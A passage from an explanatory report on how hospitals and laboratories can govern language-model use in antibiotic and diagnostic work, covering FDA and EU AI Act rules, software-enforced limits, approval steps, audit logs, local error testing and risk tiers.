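| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also analyses the image |
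| Finds lung cancer drugs that match the result of an FDA-authorised mutation test | Recommends drugs from a file of the patient's genetic variants |

The antibiotic example reflects a change of policy. Covington, a law firm, explains that the FDA's 2022 guidance required software to offer a list of options, even when only one made clinical sense. The FDA still thinks that a single specific output fails the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The change is sensible, because doctors soon learn to ignore a list padded with drugs nobody would choose. But Covington points out that the new guidance doesn't include a method for deciding whether only one option is appropriate. For many infections, two drugs would work and differ mainly in their side effects or in how much they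 contribute to resistance.

The FDA has also changed its reasoning about urgent decisions. In 2022 it held that software for time-critical use failed the third criterion. It now says such software fails the fourth, because a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and because automation bias increases under time pressure. The practical result is much the same, and Covington notes that the guidance still doesn't define "time-critical". An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, clearly qualifies, since the FDA lists one as a device, but choosing tablets for a mild urine infection probably doesn't. Choosing treatment for a patient with a fever whose susceptibility results will arrive tomorrow is harder to classify.

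The FDA recommends that developers satisfy the fourth criterion by describing in plain language what information the software uses, how they built and tested it, and what is missing for a particular patient. They should put the most useful details first, so that the doctor doesn't have to search through pages of background.

One of the FDA's examples fails only this criterion. The software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It counts as a device because the doctor can't see which parts of the patient's record it considered, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or what most influenced the recommendation.

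A doctor who pastes a case into a general-purpose chatbot is often in the same position. The chatbot may also answer from its training text, while the FDA expects recommendations to come from well-understood and accepted sources such as clinical guidelines. The FDA doesn't explain in its guidance how the criteria apply to chatbots. Covington sees the lack of any mention of AI in the guidance as a possible sign that the agency is still working out its position.

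The FDA counts genetic sequences as patterns, along with files that list how a patient's DNA differs from a reference. Software that analyses either to find mutations or explain their clinical relevance therefore fails the first criterion, however clearly it shows its reasoning.

The FDA's sequencing examples all concern patients' own DNA. If the same reasoning applies to bacterial DNA, as the wording suggests, a tool that reads the genome from the urine sample and advises on treatment is a device. A tool that starts from a reported susceptibility result, such as "resistant to ceftriaxone", and looks up the guideline is more likely to be exempt. A list of resistance genes is harder to classify. It looks like a finished result, but the FDA also treats filtered lists of disease-related variants as patterns, so a laboratory shouldn't assume that software that interprets its gene list is exempt.

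The guidance offers little help to a public health agency. Its fourth criterion refers to decisions about an individual patient, and none of the guidance's examples detects outbreaks or advises on closing a ward. The four criteria only exempt software from the device rules. A tool that doesn't meet them is a device if it fits the general definition, which includes software intended for the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease. An agency that wants to use an outbreak tool should ask the FDA whether the tool is a device, and it needs its own approval rule either way.

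### Where European law draws it

The European Union's AI Act places demanding requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two routes into this class. One covers AI that is itself a product under certain European safety laws, or a safety component of such a product, if an outside body has to assess the product before sale. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives medical devices as an example.

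The other route is a fixed list of uses in eight areas, such as employment, education and policing. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions emergency triage and eligibility for healthcare among these uses. Disease surveillance is not on the list, so an outbreak detector that isn't a medical device may fall outside both routes. As in the United States, the rules are clearer about the care of individual patients than about monitoring a whole ward.

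A system on the list can still avoid the high-risk class if it meets one of four conditions and does not profile people. This exemption does not apply to the product route, so if an antibiotic adviser is a medical device that needs outside assessment, its developer can't avoid the high-risk class by arguing that the model only does preparatory work.

The conditions are still useful to a laboratory, because they try to define how small a model's part in a decision has to be before the risk is low. The laboratory tasks in this table are illustrations, not legal classifications:

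| Condition in the AI Act | A task that would fit | A task that would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sort genome reports by species | Rank them by how worrying they look |
| Improving the result of a finished human activity | Flag a contradiction in a signed report | Replace the report's conclusion |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Show that last year's reports treated the same result in two ways | Propose a new result for each patient |
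| A preparatory task | Find the guideline on ceftriaxone | Recommend a drug for this patient |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these conditions narrowly. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" is more than a procedural task, because the labels can affect how someone assesses the case. Preparatory work can include providing general background information, but not making a specific recommendation on the case. The Commission would assess linked models together, so if a developer used one model to summarise, a second to rank and a third to draft the order, they would count as a single system.

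Human review also has a different legal effect in Europe. In the United States, a professional's ability to review the basis for a recommendation can help take software outside the device rules. Under the European Commission's draft, requiring human approval doesn't alone take a system out of the high-risk class, because the law already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The amount of human involvement affects the classification only as evidence that the model's task is as limited as the developer claims. A laboratory that assigns its own tiers as if nobody will review the output is already following the European approach.

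These high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. One reason was a delay in writing the technical standards, only one of which had appeared by October 2026, according to an updated version of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Systems already on the market when the rules start will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly, although Legal 500 mentions a separate provision for systems that public authorities use.

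The guidelines are not final either. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and has until August 2027 to issue the final version. In November 2026, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft. A hospital buying a tool now should therefore ask the developer how it would classify the tool under the narrow reading, since the final guidelines may not allow a more generous one.

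### What terms of service can and can't do

The provider of a general-purpose model can forbid medical or other high-risk uses in its terms of service. Freshfields explains that, under the Commission's draft, this would not be enough to keep the model out of the high-risk class. If the provider markets the model as suitable for almost anything, the model's intended purpose may include high-risk uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

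A customer such as a hospital may also take on the legal duties of a provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. A hospital should take legal advice before adding its antibiotic guidelines to a general chatbot, renaming it, and telling doctors to consult it about patients.

A hospital should read a provider's terms before choosing a model, because the terms may prohibit its intended use. But they are a weak safeguard on the ward, because they won't stop a tired doctor from asking the model about a dose.

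### Building limits into the software

A limit works better when the software enforces it. The most basic limit is to give the model no power to act. For example, the account it runs under can read laboratory results but has no permission to send a report, order a drug or publish a notice. An instruction such as "never order drugs" is weaker because it works only if the model follows it every time.

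The software can also withhold a recommendation until certain evidence is on file. Cao and Chen (2026) describe such a checker for lung disease in *VeriDx*. They used 2,563 guidelines and reference documents to write a profile of each disease, and doctors reviewed the profiles. Each profile lists the evidence needed for a diagnosis, the findings that count against it, similar diseases, and the tests that distinguish them.

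When a model proposes a diagnosis, the checker marks each requirement as satisfied, unresolved or violated. If nobody has done a test, the checker treats the result as unresolved, not negative. It can delay the final diagnosis while important requirements remain unresolved, but it may remove a diagnosis only if there is explicit evidence against it. A chatbot misses this distinction when it turns "no resistance gene found" into "susceptible".

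A laboratory could write a much shorter profile for the claim that the urine isolate is resistant to ceftriaxone:

| Required evidence | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Species | *E. coli* | Satisfied |
| Allele and coverage | *blaCTX-M-15*, complete | Satisfied |
| Tool and database release | Both recorded | Satisfied |
| Susceptibility test for ceftriaxone | Not finished | Unresolved |

Because one field is unresolved, the software prints "resistance gene found, susceptibility test pending" and leaves the drug recommendation blank. A doctor who can't wait for the test sees the evidence so far and the on-call microbiologist's phone number. However, someone has to write and update a profile for each species and drug. If the profile omits an important test, the checker won't detect that it is missing.

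The entries should come directly from the laboratory's records where possible, because a model may rely on a false one. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which researchers added invented details, such as a false laboratory value, to medical questions. The models relied on the invented details in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the measures taken to prevent it.

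Models are poor at judging when they know too little to answer, so the decision should not be left to them, even though that would be simpler. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study of 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches. When the models had the complete history, they recognised in 5.2% of cases that they could not yet decide. When they had only 20% of the information, they did so in just 13.8% of cases, and they did not consider a wider range of diagnoses.

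Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't reliably help. In one test, prompting models to gather more history lowered their diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%. A fixed structure seems to work better. In a randomised study of 13,917 people, AI agents that systematically interviewed users about their symptoms before making a diagnosis outperformed agents that let the user guide the conversation. The required fields in the ceftriaxone example apply the same idea, since the laboratory decides in advance what information the model must have.

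Another option is to withhold any answer whose confidence score falls below a threshold. Sivanathan and colleagues report on an autonomous primary care system that did this. Its leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters that passed the threshold. The threshold removed 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the right one.

Abstention also creates extra work for clinicians. In the encounters that the threshold excluded, the system's diagnosis still matched the clinician's 87.0% of the time, so most of the answers it would have withheld were probably right. A clinician would have had to redo that work. A stricter threshold catches more errors but creates more work. A hospital can justify a strict threshold for choosing an antibiotic, where a mistake could harm a patient, but might accept a looser one for sorting reports.

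None of these limits deals well with omissions, because blocking bad recommendations does not add missing ones. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a benchmark of 4,249 real management decisions on which 76.6% of models' errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. A checklist of necessary tests can help if it appears on the screen whether or not the model mentions the tests.

### How much an approval step stops

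An approval step requires a professional to accept the model's recommendation before it affects a patient. A study in sixteen Kenyan primary care clinics, which Sivanathan and colleagues summarise, gives an idea of how many harmful recommendations clinicians stop. The model's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 7.8% of encounters included a harmful recommendation. The most common problems were an unsuitable medicine (46.2%) and the omission of an important possible diagnosis (31.6%).

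Clinicians adopted the harmful advice at least partly in 59% of those encounters. At these rates, 1,000 encounters would include 78 with harmful advice, and clinicians would follow some or all of it in 46. Follow-up found that no patient had come to harm as a result, which could mean that most of the errors were minor or that someone corrected them in time. These figures leave out any mistakes by clinicians that the model prevented, so they can't show whether the clinics were better off with it. Still, clinicians accepted harmful advice often enough that a hospital shouldn't treat their approval as proof that advice is safe.

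Closer supervision is possible in a trial. In a feasibility study with 100 urgent care patients, a diagnostic system called AMIE interviewed each patient some days before the appointment, after clinic staff had ruled out emergencies. A physician supervised every conversation and could stop it, and AMIE produced only a list of possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with a provider. This is a good way to find out how a tool behaves, but having a physician watch every conversation would save a clinic little time, so everyday use would need a different arrangement.

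One alternative is to let the clinician decide first. She records her choice of antibiotic, and the model then checks it against the test results and guidelines. If the model fails or flags no contradiction, her decision stands. If it flags one, she has to consider the warning, but the software can't change the prescription. This resembles the AI Act's condition about improving a completed human activity. She could still wrongly change her decision because of a mistaken warning, so the model should have to cite the test result or guideline behind it.

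If different people review the laboratory finding, the outbreak claim and the response, the software needs a separate approval button for each. With a single button, a microbiologist who approves a genome comparison could trigger a ward closure, which only the infection control team and hospital managers should authorise.

### The case for letting models act alone

All these limits take up professionals' time, and some patients have no professional available. If a model gives better advice than the clinician who has to approve it, the approval step may also make the result worse. Sivanathan and colleagues argue against letting models triage patients alone, but they report some impressive results for the other side:

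- In a blinded comparison on real emergency department cases, OpenAI's o1 did better than attending physicians at every stage the researchers measured.
- An agent tested on more than 500 past emergency cases reportedly outperformed physicians on a matched subset.
- In the study of 13,917 people, the agents that conducted systematic interviews produced more accurate lists of possible diagnoses than clinicians who worked from the same conversations.

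The main objection is that most tests give the model information a clinician has already collected and tidied up. In practice, a patient may leave out the most important detail. In one example, a 41-year-old woman reports a headache that began the day before. She doesn't mention that the pain came on suddenly and peaked within seconds, which would suggest bleeding around the brain. The model doesn't ask how the headache started, and it recommends routine follow-up.

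The source of the information can greatly affect how well a model performs. In a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public, three models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers gave them the text directly. When participants consulted the models in conversation, the figure fell below 34.5%, and participants did no better than a control group without AI. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, so current ones might do better.

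The more favourable studies also tended to leave out difficult patients. The autonomous primary care study included only encounters about a single problem with a fairly definite diagnosis. The emergency agent worked from histories that clinicians had already written, and its developers excluded cases with incomplete records. Even o1 did not include dangerous diagnoses significantly more often than the physicians it otherwise outperformed. Large trials with real patients could settle some of these questions, but a review of 4,609 studies found only nineteen prospective, randomised studies based on real-world data.

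Sivanathan and colleagues go further and argue that larger models alone won't solve the problem. They say developers train models to produce probable and helpful text, which doesn't teach a model that missing a brain haemorrhage is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. This part of the argument is less certain, because results from the agents with systematic interviews suggest that developers can add the missing behaviour through the design of the conversation. Sivanathan and colleagues accept this, but reply that accuracy on everyday illnesses doesn't show that an agent will catch the rare dangerous one. On present evidence, their reply seems right for triage.

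Their paper is a perspective that argues a case about patients who arrive with an undiagnosed problem and have little or no contact with a clinician. They state that they do not oppose tools for clinicians. The paper therefore has little bearing on whether a laboratory could safely automate a narrow task with complete records.

They propose three requirements for evidence that could justify autonomous triage. Testers should withhold varying amounts of information. The scoring should penalise missed emergencies heavily and also count needless referrals. If the test uses simulated patients, its developers should show that the simulation resembles real cases, contains a realistic number of rare emergencies and predicts results with real patients.

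A laboratory could use this method before it automates part of its reporting. It could take old reports with known outcomes, delete the species from some and the susceptibility result from others, and count how often the tool declines to give a conclusion. Because a tool that always declines would pass this test but be useless, the laboratory should also run it on complete reports.

The laboratory can then decide separately which actions the model may take without approval. If the model orders an unnecessary confirmatory test for ESBLs, the laboratory loses some materials and a technician's time, but if it cancels a necessary one, a patient may stay on a drug that doesn't work. The laboratory could reasonably let the model add a test or move a report up the queue, but require approval before it cancels a test or moves a report down. Even added tests need a daily limit, since too many unnecessary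 ones would delay urgent samples.

Repeat prescriptions are a harder case. A doctor has already chosen the drug, and a late renewal can harm the patient, so there is a good argument for automating simple renewals. But the patient's kidney function may have declined since the last prescription, or another doctor may have added a medicine that interacts with the drug. Covington includes AI-generated renewals among the products that the FDA's guidance doesn't directly address. Automatic renewal would be easier to defend if the software required a recent kidney test and an up-to-date list of medicines, and sent the request to a doctor whenever either was missing.

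## Keeping records, measuring errors and changing a task's tier

Suppose a patient's urine infection comes back in January, and the doctor asks the laboratory whether October's finding of ceftriaxone resistance came from the susceptibility test or from a language model's reading of the bacterium's genes. If the laboratory kept only the final report, nobody can tell her. The laboratory also can't count how often the model has been wrong or judge whether the task is in the right tier.

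### What to record

Ang and colleagues propose ten items as a minimum. Here they are for one report on an *E. coli* isolate with *blaCTX-M-15*, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.5, OpenAI, hospital account, 5 October 2026 |
| Purpose | Draft the interpretation; not used to find the gene or choose a drug |
| Input | Gene table and susceptibility results, without name or ward |
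| Prompt | Laboratory template 7, saved |
| Handling of the output | Edited: "resistant to all cephalosporins" became "resistant to ceftriaxone" |
| Check of citations | None in the output |
| Check of code | No code generated |
| Check against databases | Complete gene confirmed with AMRFinderPlus; software version, thresholds and database release of 3 August 2026 on file |
| Expert review | Clinical microbiologist, who compared the draft with the gene table and test results |
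| Availability | Prompt, draft, final text and checks in the laboratory's records system |

If the curators later change which drugs they link to an allele, the laboratory can use the database entry to find every report that relied on the August release. The edit records an overinterpretation that the reviewer caught, and a few hundred such edits would show which mistakes the model makes most often.

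The list is mainly for researchers who have to explain their methods. A laboratory that reports on patients should add to it the task's tier at the time of the report and any later result that contradicted it.

Sharpton and colleagues ask for much less. They want researchers to be able to say which models they used (with the version or date), what they used them for, how they verified the output, and what human judgement they applied. For the same report, two sentences would be enough: "GPT-5.5 drafted the interpretation on 5 October 2026. A microbiologist checked it against the gene table and susceptibility results, and narrowed one claim." This record would answer most of the doctor's question, but it wouldn't help the laboratory find the reports affected by a database change.

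Sharpton and colleagues argue that logging every interaction is neither practical nor necessary. They are surely right if staff fill in the forms by hand, since 10,000 reports a year would take 500 hours at three minutes each. The argument is weaker when software records the model, date, prompt and database release automatically, and the reviewer only enters what she checked and changed. They also make an exception for prompts that shape results systematically, which they would document like any other method. A template that runs on 10,000 reports clearly falls under that exception.

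A full log also has a privacy cost, since it may become a second store of patient data that needs its own access rules. So it makes sense to keep more only where the stakes are higher:

- **Low tier:** nothing for a private explanation, and a line of disclosure for edited text if the journal or employer wants one.
- **Moderate tier:** the four answers, any prompt that staff reuse, and the tests they ran on code.
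- **High and very high tiers:** all ten items for every output.

Mohammad and co-authors likewise introduce audit logs at their moderate tier.

In the high tiers, records need to show whether someone did the required check, as well as the prompts and outputs. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* gives a hypothetical case in which a junior clinician accepts a model's warning about a drug interaction and wrongly changes a patient's medication. The audit trail shows that the rules required formal verification of such claims and that nobody documented any. The hospital can then investigate why its system allowed the change, instead of only blaming the clinician.

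### Measuring errors on local cases

The edits in the log understate the error rate because they include only the mistakes reviewers noticed. To find the others, the laboratory needs cases with known answers, such as old isolates with finished susceptibility tests. If the tool will be used to interpret genes before the test is finished, the laboratory withholds the test result from the model and checks the model's answer against it.

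For each case, Ang and colleagues recommend settling beforehand the reference answer, the expected evidence, the database versions and the acceptable ways to express uncertainty. Otherwise someone will have to decide afterwards whether "probably resistant" counts as an error for a susceptible isolate, and may be tempted to favour the model.

Unsafe errors should be counted separately. Suppose model A makes 12 mistakes in 300 cases, all of them clumsy or incomplete descriptions that wouldn't change anyone's treatment. Model B makes five mistakes in the same number of cases, but two of them would have led a doctor to a drug that fails. B is more accurate (98.3% against 96%) but more dangerous. Ang and colleagues suggest measuring an "unsafe-actionable-output rate", though they don't define it precisely. A laboratory could count any output that would lead a reasonable reader to take a harmful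 action. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Vascular Surgery Cases* breaks down unsafe recommendations by model and by disease, which can reveal a weakness that doesn't show in the overall rate.

The choice of cases matters as much as the number. Suppose 5% of the laboratory's reports are difficult, perhaps because the gene is incomplete, and the model gets a tenth of those dangerously wrong but makes no unsafe errors elsewhere. It would then produce 50 unsafe reports in every 10,000. A random sample of 300 would contain about 15 difficult cases, and there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the model would make no unsafe errors in them (0.9¹⁵ = 0.21), in which case the laboratory could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

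It should therefore keep a second set of only rare and difficult cases. The model gives unsafe answers in 10% of these cases, so with 100 of them it could expect about ten unsafe errors. It can't use this set to estimate the overall rate, which is only 0.5% across all reports. Staff can use the random sample to estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, and the difficult set to help find out where it fails.

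Staff need to run both sets again after any change of model, prompt or database. Comparing the old and new answers case by case is worthwhile because a new version can break four cases and still score higher overall by fixing six others. If staff rewrite the prompt to fix failures in the test, they also need fresh cases, because otherwise they are testing the model on questions they have already helped it with.

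### Is 300 cases enough?

Suppose a laboratory tests 300 independent, randomly chosen cases and finds no unsafe errors. This doesn't mean the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no unsafe error in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.00994, or about 1%

A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of cases. These are the bounds for other results, and what each would mean for a laboratory that issues 10,000 reports a year:

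| Test result | 95% upper bound | Unsafe reports a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unsafe error in 300 | 1.6% | About 160 |
| None in 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| None in 1,000 | 0.3% | About 30 |
| None in 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |
| None in 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

About 100 reports is the highest number consistent with the test results, and the true number may be five or zero.

An upper bound of 1% on the error rate is probably good enough for a tool that sorts reports into folders by species, but it doesn't justify removing the reviewer from one that tells doctors which antibiotics will work. If the true rate were 1% and the reviewer caught 70% of the errors, about 30 unsafe reports would go out each year with her and 100 without her. The laboratory can't easily solve this with more testing, because lowering the bound to one unsafe report a year would take three years' worth of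 cases.

People make unsafe errors too, so the laboratory should run the same cases through its current method. If microbiologists working without the model make three unsafe errors in the 300 cases and the model makes none, that is some evidence that the model is safer, though a difference of three could easily be luck.

All these figures assume that the cases are independent. If the 300 isolates come from 30 outbreaks, and the bacteria within each outbreak are nearly identical, the laboratory has tested something closer to 30 cases. The upper bound is then about 10%, or 1,000 reports a year. Choosing one isolate per outbreak avoids this.

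### When a task should move up a tier

An incident is the clearest reason to move a task to a stricter tier. If an unsafe interpretation reaches a doctor, the laboratory should apply the next tier's checks to that kind of report while someone searches the log for similar cases. It should take near misses just as seriously. If reviewers catch 70% of unsafe drafts and have stopped seven this year, about three others have probably gone out. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* includes a standard form for reporting incidents and near misses, so a hospital doesn't have to write its own.

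A new audience can raise a task's tier even if the output stays the same, for example when the laboratory starts using its research script for patients' reports or puts an explanation written for trainees into a patient leaflet.

It is less clear whether a new model version should change a task's tier. Devanand and colleagues base their tiers on clinical context and consequences, not on the model's sophistication, and a wrong antibiotic does the same harm whichever version recommended it. But the laboratory's test results apply to the old version. A sensible compromise is to apply the next tier's checks until the new version has passed the local tests. The laboratory needs to know when the version changes, so it should use a fixed version if the provider offers one. If not, it can run 30 old cases each month, which takes little effort but reliably detects only large changes. This run has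 a 96% chance of catching at least one unsafe error if the rate has jumped to 10%, but only a 45% chance if the rate is 2%.

Drift in how a tool is used is the hardest change to notice because nobody decides on it. For example, a hospital might introduce a tool to summarise genome reports, and six months later staff might be asking what to prescribe in a third of their prompts. The hospital could detect this by comparing a random sample of prompts with the written statement of use every few months. It could then move the task to a higher tier or block the new use.

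Agents carry out several steps without asking for approval at each one, so they can move into riskier work within a single request. An agent might begin with a literature search and end by drafting advice for the ward. According to FedScoop, agents made up almost 10% of CDC's roughly 100 uses of AI in 2025, and the agency's new strategy encourages more. As with any mixed request, the tier is that of the riskiest step, and the log should record every step.

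### When a task can move down

A task needs good test results to move down a tier, but they show only that errors are uncommon. The laboratory also needs a reason to think that the remaining errors will do less harm or be easier to catch. One such reason would be a new automatic check, such as software that compares every statement about resistance with the finished susceptibility test and holds back any report where they disagree. The laboratory would then no longer depend on a tired reviewer to notice these errors.

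Moving only part of a task to a lower tier is often safer than moving all of it. For example, if all the unsafe errors in testing involved incomplete genes, reports with a complete gene and a matching susceptibility result could go to a lower tier, while the others kept full expert review. Someone other than the manager whose budget benefits should approve the change, and it should be easy to reverse.

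Reviewing a random sample is a good way to monitor a task after it moves to a lower tier, but a poor substitute for its earlier safeguards. If 50 of 10,000 reports are unsafe and a microbiologist reads a random 1,000, she will see about five of the unsafe ones. That may be enough to reveal a problem, but the other 45 or so will already have been sent out.

### Do better models make fixed tiers obsolete?

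There is a good case for revising safeguards as models change. GPT-4 raised false ESBL alarms in Zurich, but GPT-5 raised hardly any in Bogotá. Rules written for the models of 2023 would still make a laboratory guard against them. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* warns that models change faster than journals can publish evaluations of them. Policies also go out of date. Public Health Wales' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance* came out in April 2026 but still describes a ChatGPT pilot as due to end in November 2025. Its next scheduled review is in February 2029.

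Sharpton and colleagues note that errors become harder to notice as models grow more fluent. Reviewers who almost never see a mistake may also stop looking for one. This is a real problem, but a simple calculation shows that it doesn't cancel the benefit of a better model. Suppose 5% of 10,000 drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of the errors, so 150 wrong reports go out. A new model cuts the error rate to 0.5%, but reviewers become complacent and catch only 40% of the errors, so 30 wrong reports go out. Even with no review at all, 50 would go out, a third as many as with the old model and careful reviewers.

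So the critics of fixed tiers are right that review becomes worth less as models improve. In this example, review at two minutes a report takes 333 hours a year and stops 20 errors, which is about 17 hours of expert time for each error. That is probably worth it to keep a patient with a bloodstream infection off a drug that won't work, but clearly not to prevent a clumsy sentence.

A task's tier should depend mainly on the harm an error could do, which doesn't shrink when the model improves. The checks within a tier can change more often, whenever local tests support it. A policy should require a review after events such as a new model or an incident, with scheduled reviews only as a fallback. If a laboratory starts using a better model for ten times as many reports, the number of errors may return to its earlier level.

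### What public health agencies do

Public Health Wales has something close to a two-tier policy. Staff may use approved tools for ordinary work, but may not use generative AI in diagnosis, treatment planning, triage or other parts of healthcare pathways without prior approval from AIDA, an internal body that also keeps a register of approved tools. Staff report incidents to the cyber security team, which makes sense for a data leak, but a microbiologist who finds a wrong resistance interpretation might not think of it as a security incident. A laboratory that copies this policy should therefore add a way to report clinical errors.

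In the United States, CDC's *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health* gives state and local agencies principles instead of requirements. It says that someone should review every output before use and that higher-risk uses need a defined oversight process, but it doesn't set out tiers or say what the process should contain. For CDC's own systems, its *AI Strategy* promises "risk-proportionate controls" on AI from outside suppliers. CDC also says its experts review all public communication materials made with generative AI before use.

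*Annex 17. Do's and Don'ts*, from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), tells the centre's trainee epidemiologists and public health microbiologists not to rely solely on AI for decisions that affect public health. It also sorts tasks by their risk to personal data and their effect on learning. Trainees may have a model revise their code, but they should avoid having it write code from scratch because they would learn less. Yet the annex also lists a data-cleaning script as an acceptable example, so two supervisors could reasonably disagree about what a trainee may do.

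Digital Watch's *Health New Zealand issues guidance on use of generative AI* reports similar limits on patient data and clinical decisions in New Zealand, where the health service says it needs more data to assess the risks.

The published results are mostly about time saved. CDC estimates that its internal chatbot saves more than 41,000 staff hours a year, based on an unpublished analysis of usage. One state health department reported that a model summarised planning sessions in about an hour and a half, compared with an estimated seven hours by hand for each session. CDC gives no error rates alongside these figures, so readers can't tell from them whether the review it recommends is working.

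### Does tiering work?

Nobody seems to have published error or harm rates from an institution before and after it adopted risk tiers. The main schemes are still untested proposals, and Devanand and colleagues had no prospective intensive care trials to draw on when they wrote theirs. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* recommends trials of its tiers before anyone adds them to clinical guidelines.

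An institution can't set a tier's checks sensibly without knowing how often errors occur in practice, and the wider research on language models in healthcare offers only limited help with this. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026), which covers research on the models rather than on tiers, reviewed 78 studies published up to April 2026. Of these, 52 used benchmarks or past records and 17 simulated a clinical workflow, together 89%. Only nine (11%) took place in real clinical care, and only nine described any monitoring after the tool came into use.

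Ferreira and Rosa propose three tiers of their own. The highest has requirements such as documented sign-off and a way for the model to decline to answer. They say the requirements for the upper two tiers are based on regulatory guidance and risk-management principles, and still need testing in real clinical settings.

Tiers seem reasonable even though no trials have tested them, since a definition of "plasmid" is unlikely to need the same checks as a choice of antibiotic. But it is still unclear whether a formal scheme works better than a simpler rule, such as sending anything that mentions a patient to an expert. A hospital group could find out by randomly assigning some of its laboratories to use the tiers and the others to use the simple rule, then comparing how many unsafe reports go out and how many hours experts spend on review.
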